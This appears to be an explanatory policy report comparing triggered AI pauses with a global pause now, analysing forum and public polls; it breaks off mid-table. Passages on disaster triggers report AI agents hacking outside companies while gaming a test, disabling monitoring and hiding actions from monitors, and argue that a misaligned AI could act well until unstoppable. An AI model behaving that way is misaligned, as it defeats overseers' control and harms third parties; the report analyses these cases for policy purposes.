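# Pausing AI after a disaster, a jump in progress or mass unemployment, compared with a global pause now

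## What an AI pause is and how the proposals differ

An AI pause is a halt to making the most capable artificial intelligence systems more capable, though people may keep using existing systems. Supporters want time for safety research, regulation and public debate to catch up with a technology that many of its developers call dangerous. Opponents doubt that a pause would hold, or expect the least careful developers to gain from it. Supporters disagree about timing. Some want a pause now, while others would start one only after a particular event, such as a major disaster, a sharp acceleration in AI progress or mass unemployment.

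Most proposals target frontier models, meaning AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. The models that qualify change as AI improves. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was a frontier model when the first large campaign for a pause began, but much stronger models overtook it long ago.

Many proposals would permit or forbid models based on their compute, the number of operations used to train or run them. A developer can calculate a training run's compute in advance, but can only discover the finished model's capabilities by testing it. A draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), contains a "Moratorium Threshold", a limit on computing power beyond which member states agree not to develop AI systems. A fixed limit weakens as training methods become more efficient, because the same number of operations then produces a more capable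 model.

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems designing and training more capable successors with little human involvement. Each generation would speed up work on the next. AI already does part of this work. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that its AI model Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The progress multiplier is how many times faster AI improves with AI's help than it would with human researchers alone. At a multiplier of 10, a year of human-only progress takes about five weeks.

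### Five questions

A complete proposal for a pause answers five questions: what stops, who stops, what starts the pause, what ends it, and who checks compliance. The best-known proposal, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (22 March 2023), asked all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It said the pause should be "public and verifiable" and include "all key actors", but it did not name an inspector. It also asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly.

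The letter called for a narrower pause than its reputation suggests. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the letter did not call for a halt to all AI research, or to the use of systems already on the market. The FAQ referred to models "larger" than GPT-4, while the letter said "more powerful". These limits differ because a smaller model can outperform a larger one. Nora Belrose, a critic of pausing, predicted in 2023 that labs would exploit such loopholes with models that have fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) but use them more efficiently. *Pause For Thought*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post reviewing that year's debate, quotes her list of objections. The GPT-4 limit is also outdated, since applying it literally today would forbid the training of new models far weaker than those on sale.

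A pause could bind one company, one country or the whole world. The campaign group PauseAI (2024) wants individual countries to pause right away, above all the United States, where nearly all the leading companies are. It also wants a global pause, because it does not expect any country or company to give up its competitive position for long while others continue.

The letter set the start and end of its pause by the calendar, and *Pause For Thought* lists critics' objections to both. Most people expected companies to need more than six months to prepare their next large training run anyway, so a six-month pause might stop nothing. Chips would keep improving during the pause, creating a compute overhang, a build-up of unused computing power that allows a sudden jump when the pause ends. A country or company that paused alone would lose part of its lead. Some participants in the debate preferred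 what the review calls a surgical pause, timed to fall just before AI becomes dangerous, when researchers have the most advanced models to study. Its length would depend on the lead over less careful rivals. If the West were on the verge of dangerous AI and China were two years behind, the pause would last slightly less than two years. But nobody may know when AI is about to become dangerous, or how long the lead is. PauseAI also sets no end date, and would continue the pause until people know how to build such systems safely and keep them under democratic control.

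As for who checks, *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper on agreements among frontier AI developers, sets out four arrangements of increasing strictness:

- Developers pause voluntarily, under public pressure.
- Developers agree among themselves to pause under certain conditions.
- A single auditor tests the models of several developers, who all pause if any one model fails.
- The law requires developers to run the tests, and to pause if they find dangerous capabilities.

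The paper considers the scheme promising but warns that an agreement among competitors to stop work could break antitrust law.

### Pacing, bans and permanent stops

Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities, whereas a pause holds the capability of the best models level. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for pacing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) and wrote that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would take the time to align their models (make them act as people intend) and safeguard them, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so.

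News reports blurred the difference between a pause and a slowdown. The Standard's *From hallucinating AI chatbots to wiping out humanity* described Amodei and the heads of rival companies as calling for a pause. TheWrap's *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* called the same proposal a slowdown and distinguished it from the halt that some lawmakers wanted. The confusion goes back at least to the 2023 letter, which cited an OpenAI remark about slowing down to support its call for a halt. OpenAI had said that the most advanced efforts might one day agree to limit the growth rate of compute for new models.

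A ban on one kind of AI system does not limit the speed of other work. The Future of Life Institute hosts the Statement on Superintelligence of September 2025, which has 134,015 signatures. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, roughly AI that surpasses people across nearly all mental tasks, until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support for doing it.

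A single law can contain both a ban and a pause. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled in the US Congress in September 2026, would permanently outlaw superintelligence and temporarily pause other advanced AI development. The bill's definition of superintelligence covers systems that match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks, and systems that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Neither part would apply to the chatbots people use now. "No one is coming to take away your ChatGPT," Casar said, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*.

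A permanent stop has no end condition, but in practice the line between it and a pause is less clear. Matthew Barnett, another participant in the 2023 debate, pointed to moratoria that began as temporary and never ended, such as the ban on above-ground nuclear tests. He thought an AI pause could also become permanent.

### The five proposals

Two small online polls in August 2025 included pauses both with and without a trigger. Both used the same 21 policy options, which ranged from subsidizing superintelligence everywhere to never building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human mental abilities. One of them, *Poll on De/Accelerating AI*, ran on LessWrong, a forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk. Its roughly 30 voters gave their strongest support to a global pause now. The table quotes five of the poll's options and shows what each specifies,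 if anything, on the five questions.

| Option | What stops | Who stops | What starts it | What ends it | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Pause AI if it causes a major disaster (e.g. like Chernobyl)" | "AI", undefined | Blank | A major disaster that AI causes | Blank | Blank |
| "Pause AI if AI is greatly accelerating the progress on AI (e.g. 10x)" | "AI", undefined | Blank | A high progress multiplier, for example 10 | Blank | Blank |
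| "Pause AI if there is mass unemployment (say >20%)" | "AI", undefined | Blank | Unemployment above roughly 20% | Blank | Blank |
| "Pause AI now if it is done globally" | "AI", undefined | The whole world | Now, provided that the pause is global | Blank | Blank |
| "Pause AI now unilaterally (one country)" | "AI", undefined | One country, unnamed | Now | Blank | Blank |

Thirteen of the 25 cells are blank, and five more contain only the word "AI". Campaigners for a pause ask for a halt to making frontier models more capable. That is a more natural reading of "pause AI" than the literal one, which could mean switching off every chatbot.

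Where an option leaves out who stops, the answer is harder to guess. Unemployment above 20% in one country might start a pause in that country or everywhere, and a voter could agree with the option while picturing either. No option specifies when the pause would end, so one voter could agree while picturing six months and another while picturing thirty years. The starting points are also imprecise, because "e.g." and "say" mark Chernobyl (the Soviet nuclear accident of 1986), the factor of ten and the 20% as illustrations, and nobody has the job of declaring that a trigger has occurred.

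The list also mixes the choice of when to pause with the choice of how many countries take part. A pause could be global or unilateral whether it starts now or after a disaster. The LessWrong poll let people vote on each option separately, so one person could support a global pause now and, failing that, a pause after a disaster.

### Three meanings of "conditional"

People who propose a "conditional pause" mean different things by the condition. Some mean a trigger, the event or measured threshold that starts a pause. The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, uses "conditional" this way in its Conditional AI Safety Treaty, described in *New AI safety treaty paper out*. Under the treaty, countries would pause AI when AI safety institutes, which assess advanced models, determine that the risks, including loss of control over AI, have become unacceptable. Development could continue until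 then.

Under a reciprocal condition, one party promises to pause if named others pause too. Republic World's *Stop the AI Race* (2026) reported on protesters in San Francisco who urged AI companies in March to commit to a "conditional pause". Before another march in the city in July, one of its organizers, Michael Trazzi, said the marchers would ask the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to promise to stop work on stronger models if China and all the other big AI companies stopped too. Such a pause could begin without a disaster, as soon as everyone agreed, but a single refusal could prevent it indefinitely. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* applies the idea to individual employees, who would pledge to leave their work on advancing AI models for at least K months if at least N colleagues at each frontier lab signed the same pledge. The proposal does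 not specify K or N.

An end condition states what must be true before a pause ends. For example, the pause in the Sanders and Casar bill would last until a new federal department was fully staffed and had written safety rules. Its start would not depend on a disaster or another country's consent.

A proposal can combine these conditions. For example, a group of countries might promise to pause once the progress multiplier passed 10, provided they all paused, and to resume only when independent scientists agreed that it was safe. "Pause AI now if it is done globally" has a reciprocal condition but no trigger, so its supporters can call it a pause now even though it may never begin.

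### From the 2023 letter to the calls of 2026

The open letter of March 2023 gathered 31,810 signatures, but no general pause followed. That September, Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism hosted an online forum debate on pausing among people who all considered AI dangerous. They variously supported a pause until a regulator was in place, the surgical pause, a total stop, and no pause at all. According to *Pause For Thought*, the organizers could find nobody to defend the letter's six-month pause, which many signatories had accepted as a compromise. The AI industry returned to the idea of pausing in 2026, as AI took over more of the work of building AI. In June Anthropic proposed a coordinated way to pause that would let companies verify whether their rivals had stopped or slowed, as Chan and O'Brien (2026) reported in *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause'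 in AI development*. In July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked outside companies. The same month, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support the development of tools for pacing. Amodei's essay and the Sanders and Casar bill followed in September. In November Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed legal speed limits on recursive self-improvement and rejected stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable".

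## How much support each kind of pause has

The two forum polls of August 2025 are the only known polls to include both triggered pauses and an immediate one, and they drew about 70 votes in total. Professional pollsters have since surveyed thousands of people in North America and Europe, but they have mostly asked whether AI is moving too fast, or whether to pause now or carry on.

### The LessWrong poll

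*Poll on De/Accelerating AI* listed its options as separate comments for readers to agree or disagree with, because LessWrong has no built-in polling tool. Three days later, after about 30 people had voted, its author summarized the main results without giving figures.

| Support | Options |
|---|---|
| Strongest | Global pause now |
| Strong | Pause after a major disaster; pause if AI greatly accelerates AI progress; make AI progress very slow through heavy regulation |
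| Moderate | Shut AI down for decades |
| Near zero | Pause at mass unemployment; unilateral pause now; ban AI agents |
| Strong opposition | Never build AGI |

LessWrong displays a net score, the votes to agree minus the votes to disagree, so a score near zero doesn't show how many people agreed. An option scores zero if 15 people agree and 15 disagree, or if two agree, two disagree and everyone else skips the question. If 30 people voted and all disagreed, the score would be minus 30. The unilateral pause and the unemployment trigger may therefore each have had a dozen supporters or hardly any.

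Only one pair of options in the poll fairly tests how many countries should pause. "Pause AI now if it is done globally" and "Pause AI now unilaterally (one country)" differ only in who pauses. The 30 voters clearly preferred the global pause, putting it at the top and the unilateral pause near zero.

No two options differ only in timing. The leading option includes the word "globally", while the triggered pauses leave open who would stop. A voter who disliked the idea of one country pausing alone might have hesitated over "Pause AI if it causes a major disaster", so some of the global pause's lead over the triggered pauses may come from its scope rather than its timing.

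Voters could also support a triggered pause as a fallback, and the author thought they were agreeing with options they considered good, even if not sufficient. If every supporter of a pause now had voted this way, the triggered pauses would have received their votes plus those of people who prefer to wait, and would probably have come first. They finished behind the immediate pause, perhaps because some of its supporters read the triggered options as advice to wait and refused to endorse them.

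The author concluded that rationalists, as many people in LessWrong's community call themselves, seem to prefer a global pause "either now or soon". The votes for a global pause support "now", but counting people who would pause after a disaster as supporting "soon" requires a forecast that a disaster is near.

### The EA Forum poll

*Polls on De/Accelerating AI* (Denkenberger, 2025) put the same options to readers of the Effective Altruism Forum (EA Forum), a site where people discuss how to do the most good with limited resources. In this poll, each voter chose one position on a scale from 1 to 21, with 21 the most restrictive. Denkenberger published percentages, which add up to 101 because of rounding. With 39 votes, they correspond to the following numbers of people.

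| Position chosen | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| Never build AGI | 13% | 5 |
| Pause now in some form | 26% | 10 |
| Pause on an event or threshold | 21% | 8 |
| Some other regulation | 31% | 12 |
| Neutral | 5% | 2 |
| Accelerate AI in a safer US lab | 5% | 2 |

Ten people chose a pause now and eight chose a triggered pause, but these counts don't show whether a global pause is more popular than a triggered one. Denkenberger included in the ten anyone who wanted a unilateral pause, and apparently anyone who wanted a shutdown lasting decades. If two of the ten wanted one of those, the global pause and the triggered pauses would each have eight supporters.

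The poll recorded only one number per voter, so it also doesn't show what else a person would accept. One voter, Arepo, weakly favored moderate regulation and realized only afterwards that some options further along the scale were also appealing, such as a pause after mass unemployment or a major disaster. Another, qwertyops900, considered anything from about 9 to 15 acceptable, a range that includes two of the triggered pauses, three bans and a liability law.

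Denkenberger suggested that people with mixed views average their positions. Suppose a voter wants a global pause now (position 18) and, failing that, a pause once AI makes AI progress ten times faster (position 10). The average is 14, the pause after a disaster, so the voter would count as supporting a trigger they had never considered.

Averages and medians make sense only if each step along the scale is more restrictive than the last. Denkenberger described the median respondent as favoring strong regulation, or a pause if a particular event or threshold occurs. But the LessWrong results cast doubt on the order of the scale. The global pause, at position 18, was the most popular option of all on LessWrong, while the unemployment trigger at 17 and the unilateral pause at 19 scored near zero. Many people evidently do not see a unilateral pause as a slightly stronger version of a global one.

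Voters in both polls selected themselves. People who read these forums are unusually interested in AI risk, and those with strong opinions had the most reason to vote. Both polls also opened by mentioning public claims about where the community stood, which gave readers who disagreed with those claims another reason to vote. On the second day of the EA Forum poll, Matthew Barnett, who had voted for no regulation and no subsidy, observed that his vote was the most favorable to acceleration so far.

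Even a random sample of 39 people would have a margin of error of about 16 percentage points, three times the gap between a pause now and a triggered pause. Self-selection adds an error that no formula can estimate, and it can change the order of the options as well as the overall level of support. For example, people who have spent years reading about an AI race with China are more likely than others to care whether a pause is global.

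### Pause or continue

The largest poll on an immediate pause covered the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, France, Spain and Germany. The polling company Public First ran it for Politico on 13–15 September 2026, questioning more than 2,000 people in each country, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. Respondents chose between pausing further development to reduce the risks, because AI is already good enough, and continuing it, because more powerful systems would bring significant benefits. Between 45.1% and 50.8% chose the pause, depending on the country, and between 30.6% and 39.8% chose to continue, according to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати*, a Ukrainian-language report on the poll.

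In all six countries, more people wanted to pause than to continue, but the share who wanted a pause exceeded half only in the United Kingdom, and by less than the margin of error. Germany had the lowest share. The Romanian news site Digi24 overstated these results when it reported a majority for a pause in the US, Canada and Europe.

In the US, 48% chose a pause, as Landymore (2026) reported in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*. Among people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024, 58% wanted to pause and 28% to continue. Donald Trump's voters were more evenly split, with 44% for pausing and 40% for continuing. About 15% of each group chose neither.

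These answers came in a week of alarming news about AI. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, had resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives, and Amodei had called for pacing a few days later. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the US Abundance Institute, told Politico that the poll fitted a classic technology panic, with few harms today and much fear of the future. He pointed out that at least a third of respondents in every country except Spain rarely or never used AI, and he expected fear to ease as people gained experience with it.

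Differences between age groups give some reason to doubt this. Young adults have led the adoption of AI in the US, so on Chilson's account they should be the calmest about it. Yet The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* describes an October poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos in which 65% of Americans under 30 considered AI bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over.

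### How the alternatives change the answer

Support for a halt in the US depends on which alternatives the pollster offers. Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the Sanders and Casar proposal in September 2026. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported that 68% supported it and 25% opposed it. Support was 72% among Democrats, 70% among independents and third-party voters, and 63% among Republicans. Because the proposal includes both a pause and a ban, the 68% may include people who care about only one of the two. Respondents also could not choose a milder law instead.

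A Quinnipiac University poll, taken after the voluntary safety agreement between President Trump and technology executives in the autumn, offered four options for the speed of AI development. By far the most popular, with 47%, was slowing down so that people could assess AI's safety. Another large group wanted a pause until safety could be assessed. The current pace had 14% support and a faster one 5%, according to Sada Elbalad's Arabic-language report, *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*.

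In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute, a US think tank, asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between pairs of policies. Its *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) gives the case for and against each policy, including the warning that premature rules would cede ground to China. The institute's *The AI Safety Majority* reports that mandatory safety standards won every pairing that included them. They beat having no regulation by 78% to 8%, and they also beat a ban on more powerful systems. A temporary ban easily beat having no regulation.

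The Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 letter, commissioned a survey of 2,000 US adults in autumn 2025. According to its report, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), nearly three-quarters supported slow, regulated development, and almost as many supported an immediate pause until developers had proved advanced AI safe. The two shares add up to well over 100%, so at least a third of respondents must have supported both.

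The table lists the share of Americans who favored a halt in each of these polls, from lowest to highest.

| What people could choose | Share for a halt | Poll |
|---|---|---|
| A ban on more powerful systems, or mandatory safety standards | 21% | AI Policy Institute |
| Pause, slow down, keep the current pace, or speed up | 30% | Quinnipiac, in Sada Elbalad |
| Pause, or continue | 48% | Politico, in Landymore |
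| A temporary ban, or no regulation | 63% | AI Policy Institute |
| Support or oppose an immediate pause until AI is proven safe | Just under two-thirds | Future of Life Institute |
| Support or oppose the Sanders and Casar proposal | 68% | Data for Progress, in Common Dreams |

The polls differ in date, sample and wording, so the alternatives they offered don't explain all of the spread. The AI Policy Institute's two results are the most informative pair because the same voters gave both. Of those voters, 63% chose a halt over no regulation, but 21% chose it over safety standards. So roughly two in five would choose a halt over no regulation but would rather have safety standards. Campaigners can therefore truthfully cite majority support for a pause, even though most voters prefer something milder.

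CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, based on a CBS News and YouGov poll of 2,051 US adults on 16–18 September. In this report's terms, that is closer to support for pacing than for a pause.

### "Too fast"

Campaigners sometimes cite polls about the pace of AI as support for a pause. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reported a poll of 2,140 US adults on 24–28 September by AP-NORC, a partnership of the Associated Press and the research organization NORC. In the poll, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, with 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans agreeing, and 8% thought it was developing too slowly. Another 27% called the pace about right, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. AP-NORC drew its respondents from a panel recruited by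 random sampling, which makes this one of the more reliable polls on the subject. But people who think AI is developing too fast may only want it to slow down a little, not pause.

Among people who gave an opinion, the share who think AI is developing too fast has risen much less since 2023 than the share among all respondents. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports that 48.9% of respondents in a 2023 survey called the pace of AI development too fast. Blue Rose Research (2026) put the figure at 57% among 6,594 people in March 2026, and AP-NORC put it at 64% in September. The first two surveys let people answer "not sure", and 18.6% and 15% did so. Excluding people who gave no opinion, the shares were about 60%, 67% and 65%, so the warnings of September 2026 made little difference.

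Answers in the 2023 survey also depended heavily on the form of the question. Fewer than half of the respondents called the pace too fast, but 71.0% agreed with the statement "I support government regulation that slows down AI development." Some people tend to agree with any statement an interviewer puts to them. Others may be unsure about the pace but see no harm in caution. Both tendencies probably raise the level of support found by yes-or-no questions about a pause.

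### Pausing alone and falling behind

No known poll has asked the public to choose between a global and a unilateral pause. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) measured agreement with "a global ban" on data centers large enough to train AI smarter than humans, but had no matching question about a ban in one country. It also averaged the answers with those to two other questions about bans.

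The nearest comparison is a Fox News poll of US voters on 15–18 May 2026, in which 51% wanted the US to coordinate AI regulation with other countries and 49% wanted it to act independently. About six in ten Democrats favored coordination, while about six in ten Republicans favored acting independently. Voters who prefer independent rules may not want the US to pause alone, since independent rules can be lax. Still, the even split suggests that the public does not share the LessWrong voters' strong preference for acting together.

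The Data for Progress result suggests the same thing. The Sanders and Casar bill would apply whether or not other countries acted, though it would direct the government to seek international agreements, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. So about two-thirds of likely voters supported something close to a unilateral pause, which roughly 30 LessWrong voters scored near zero. The public may be more willing to pause before other countries do, or many respondents may not have thought about China, which the forum voters almost certainly considered.

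An older poll by America's New Majority Project, a conservative group, partly supports the second explanation. Two-thirds of Americans preferred policies that would limit rapid AI development in the US. Mentioning that China might take the lead raised support for fast development by 14 points, though not to a majority, and opponents of a unilateral pause can point to that rise. The poll also found that 74% did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to keep an agreement to limit AI, which opponents of a global pause can cite.

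When pollsters explicitly ask people to weigh AI safety against their country's position in AI, respondents usually favor safety. Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that a majority of the 2,702 registered US voters surveyed by Change Research in April 2026 preferred stricter regulation, even if the US might lose its lead. In the Politico poll, 53% of respondents in both Canada and the United Kingdom would let their country fall behind for the sake of safety, Digi24 reported, though neither country leads in AI. Nearly half of Trump's voters said that the US should not fall behind, even if staying ahead meant taking risks.

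When polls don't force a choice, many people want both safety and the lead. CBS News found that Americans wanted to slow AI development and also to develop AI faster than China. In the Quinnipiac poll, 81% put safety ahead of leading the race and 69% called it important to keep competing with China, so at least half of the respondents gave both answers. Someone could consistently hold both views by hoping that China slows down too, or that the US can use part of its lead to work on safety, but neither hope is compatible with a long pause by the US alone.

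Pew Research Center (2026) found in June that 54% of Republicans but only 34% of Democrats considered it important for the US to be the world leader in AI. Mentioning the race with China in a poll question is therefore likely to reduce support for a pause more among Republicans than among Democrats.

### What is known about the triggers

No known poll has asked the general public whether AI development should pause after a disaster, at a given progress multiplier or at a given rate of unemployment. The closest is a survey about jobs, conducted in 11 countries in spring 2024 and described in Sacchi and Buzzelli (2026), *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety*. Respondents considered scenarios in which AI had different effects on employment. Demand for strict regulation of AI in the workplace was highest in the scenario where jobs disappeared and firms made no extra profit. It fell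 sharply when AI also created new jobs. The scenario affected answers across the political spectrum, and mattered more than respondents' own left-right position.

This is evidence that many people would tighten the rules on AI in response to job losses, which is the idea behind an unemployment trigger. It also suggests that a single number such as 20% would poorly capture what they want, because their answers depended on both who gained and how many lost. But strict rules for AI at work would still let developers train stronger models, so support for such rules does not imply support for a pause.

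The public may well rank the triggers differently from the LessWrong voters, who gave the unemployment trigger much less support than the other two. In the ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll, 65% of Americans saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs, while 33% saw a high risk of human extinction. People worried mainly about work have a reason to prefer the unemployment trigger, but they might prefer retraining, shorter hours or cash payments to any pause. The pollsters did not ask which of these people would choose.

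No known survey of AI researchers compares support for triggered and immediate pauses, or for global and unilateral ones. Hundreds of employees of AI companies have signed statements such as *Pacing the Frontier*, but the signatures don't show what colleagues who did not sign think, or which other policies the signatories would accept.

### Opinion outside the West

A global pause would need the consent of governments whose citizens appear in few of these polls. Politico's poll covered six Western countries and not China. People elsewhere may feel more positive about AI. Gallup found that in 34 of 37 countries more adults had positive than negative feelings about it, as Chalfant (2026) reported in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*. Someone can like AI and still want a pause, though, just as many people in the Future of Life Institute's survey liked two policies that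 campaigners usually present as rivals.

Many Europeans have no firm opinion about AI. Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets* discusses a nine-country survey in which between 41% and 45% of people in several European countries were neutral about AI or answered "don't know". Far fewer are undecided when a pollster offers only a pause or continued development, so some of the support for each option in Politico's poll is probably weakly held.

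### How far the polls settle the ranking

Only the LessWrong poll supports the claim that a global pause now is more popular than a triggered pause. The poll is fairly good evidence that its voters preferred a global pause to a unilateral one, because those options differed only in scope. It is weaker evidence that they preferred pausing now to waiting for a disaster or a sharp acceleration, because those options differed in both scope and timing. Surveys of the public don't confirm either preference. Many people in the West would pause AI now if the alternative were unrestricted development, but nobody has asked them whether they would rather wait for a trigger, and Americans seem more open to acting alone than the forum voters were.

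A better poll would compare pauses of the same scope. Pollsters could ask a random half of a large sample about a global pause now and the other half about a global pause after a major AI disaster, then do the same for a pause by one country. They would also need to ask people for their second choice. If most supporters of a pause now would accept a pause after a disaster, but most supporters of a pause after a disaster would reject one now, the pause after a disaster would have wider support even if fewer people ranked it first.

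## Pausing after an AI disaster

Some people would let AI development continue until an AI system does serious, undeniable harm, and pause it then. They are counting on a warning shot, a harmful but survivable AI event that reveals a larger danger. Under their plan, nobody has to give up the benefits of AI because of a forecast. People who doubt the danger can promise to stop if events prove them wrong, which would give those who fear it a commitment that few governments will make today. Pausing after a disaster had strong support in the LessWrong poll, though less than a global pause now.

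### What counts as a disaster

The poll gave Chernobyl as its example, but the size of that disaster depends on which harms are counted. About 30 people died within months, from the explosion or acute radiation sickness. Estimates of eventual cancer deaths run from thousands to tens of thousands, and the authorities moved more than 300,000 people from their homes. A trigger set at 50 deaths would not have started a pause in 1986 if officials had counted only the early deaths.

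SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, has a more exact definition. It covers a single incident in which a frontier model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The model must have helped someone make a weapon of mass destruction, escaped its developer's control, or committed a serious crime such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. The law uses this definition for safety planning and reporting, but a government could adapt it to trigger a pause. Four cases show how well it would work.

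A self-driving car that kills a pedestrian falls far below the threshold for harm. A frontier model that ordered the wrong drugs for 60 hospital patients would pass it, but probably wouldn't fit any of the three kinds of incident. That may be the right result, since the hospital could switch the system off and people would learn little from the accident about more capable models. Harm spread across many incidents is harder to judge. Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that at least eight states are suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice and coaches people to kill themselves or others. Even if such cases caused more than 50 deaths in total, no single incident would reach the threshold.

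**An attack by people using AI.** If terrorists released a virus that a model had helped them design, investigators would have to judge how much the terrorists could have done without the model. In other cases the link to AI is even weaker. British Columbia has sued OpenAI over a mass school shooting, alleging that the company failed to report the shooter's violent activity on ChatGPT, as Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) reports. The shooting would not count as a disaster that AI caused, because the allegation is about the company's failure to act. Letting attacks trigger a pause would also let attackers choose when it begins.

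A near miss with no deaths and little damage, such as an AI agent breaking into another company, does not meet the definition, however alarming the agent's behavior. The nuclear industry rates close calls on a seven-level scale, whose lower levels include safety system failures that hurt nobody. An AI trigger could also include near misses, but it might then start pauses very often. California's attorney general counts 80 known incidents, including the break-in at Hugging Face described below.

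No threshold for a pause helps if humans lose control of an AI and nobody notices, because nobody would know there was anything to measure. A commenter on *Poll on De/Accelerating AI* asked what would happen if there were no publicly visible Chernobyl. The commenter's example came from AI 2027, a fictional forecast in which researchers catch a misaligned AI system in time. The commenter noted that even the forecast's authors doubt that anyone would catch it.

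Somebody must also declare that an AI disaster has happened. The company responsible has a reason to dispute the cause, and so does a government that fears losing its lead in AI. An independent board, like those that investigate plane crashes, would be more credible but slower. A law could require a short provisional pause while the board investigates.

### Whether a warning comes first, and whether anyone sees it

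The argument for waiting has four premises:

1. A survivable AI disaster comes before an unsurvivable one.
2. People can see it and trace it to AI.
3. It makes them willing to act.
4. They act by pausing AI development, and not in some other way.

All four must be true. If each had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, there would be a 41% chance that all four are true.

The first premise is plausible because in most industries small accidents are far more frequent than large ones, and developers build weaker AI systems before stronger ones. But if an AI system had goals that conflicted with its developers' goals, and understood its situation well enough, it would have a reason to behave well until nobody could stop it. Its first serious misbehavior might then be irreversible.

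Defenders of the premise can answer that real systems have shown no such patience. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were trying to cheat on a test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that some disrupted one another's work and others refused to take part. Redwood Research, an outside group that OpenAI brought in, attributed the behavior to the pursuit of high scores, not a longer-term scheme (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). Systems like these will probably cause trouble that people can see.

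That answer is a better reason to expect near misses than disasters. The premise holds only if there is a period when AI can kill many people or wreck vital infrastructure but cannot yet prevent people from regaining control. That period could last for years and would probably include a disaster if capabilities grow slowly, but it could pass in months without one if AI greatly speeds up AI research. Developers are also training models to avoid the clumsy failures. OpenAI is now teaching its models to stop safely when a task is impossible and to distrust unauthorized instructions. This training makes the models safer if it changes what they pursue. If it only teaches them to avoid what monitors catch, it removes the warnings without reducing the danger.

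The second premise held for Chernobyl because radiation crossed borders. The Soviet government admitted the accident only after workers at a Swedish power plant detected fallout two days after the explosion. Evidence of an AI failure is mostly in computer logs, which belong to the developer and may be open to tampering by an AI system. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to California's complaint. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that in the same month Redwood and METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, described a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring.

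Still, mass deaths would bring in investigators with far greater powers than a company's security team. OpenAI also reconstructed more than two months of its agents' activity afterwards, down to individual messages. A disaster large enough to meet the threshold would therefore be hard to miss. It is less certain that investigators could trace it to AI, especially if the system belonged to a secretive government.

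### What nuclear accidents led to

Public alarm may fade, or people may blame a careless operator and move on. Three nuclear accidents test the third premise: the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, the explosion at Chernobyl in 1986, and the meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan in 2011.

Germany's response to the Fukushima accident is the best example of an accident creating the will to act. In late 2010 the German government extended the working lives of its nuclear reactors. Within days of the accident it took the oldest ones offline, and that summer parliament voted to close the rest by 2022, although nuclear power supplied about a fifth of the country's electricity. The accident happened in Japan, and its immediate cause was a tsunami of a kind that Germany does not face. But Germany had a large antinuclear movement dating from the 1970s, and an earlier government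 had passed a phase-out in 2002, so the accident brought back a policy that many Germans already wanted.

AI may already have a public of this kind, since most Americans think it is developing too fast. Among people with an opinion, the share who think so barely changed between March and September, so the incidents of summer 2026 do not seem to have enlarged this public. Supporters of a pause after a disaster can reply that those incidents killed nobody, and that a real disaster would have a much greater effect.

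The fourth premise is harder to defend, because willingness to act can lead to inspections, lawsuits or better engineering as easily as to a pause. The table shows what eight countries did after a nuclear accident.

| Country | Accident | First response | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Three Mile Island | Regulators issued no new operating licenses until 1980 | Operating reactors rose from about 70 to about 110 by 1990 |
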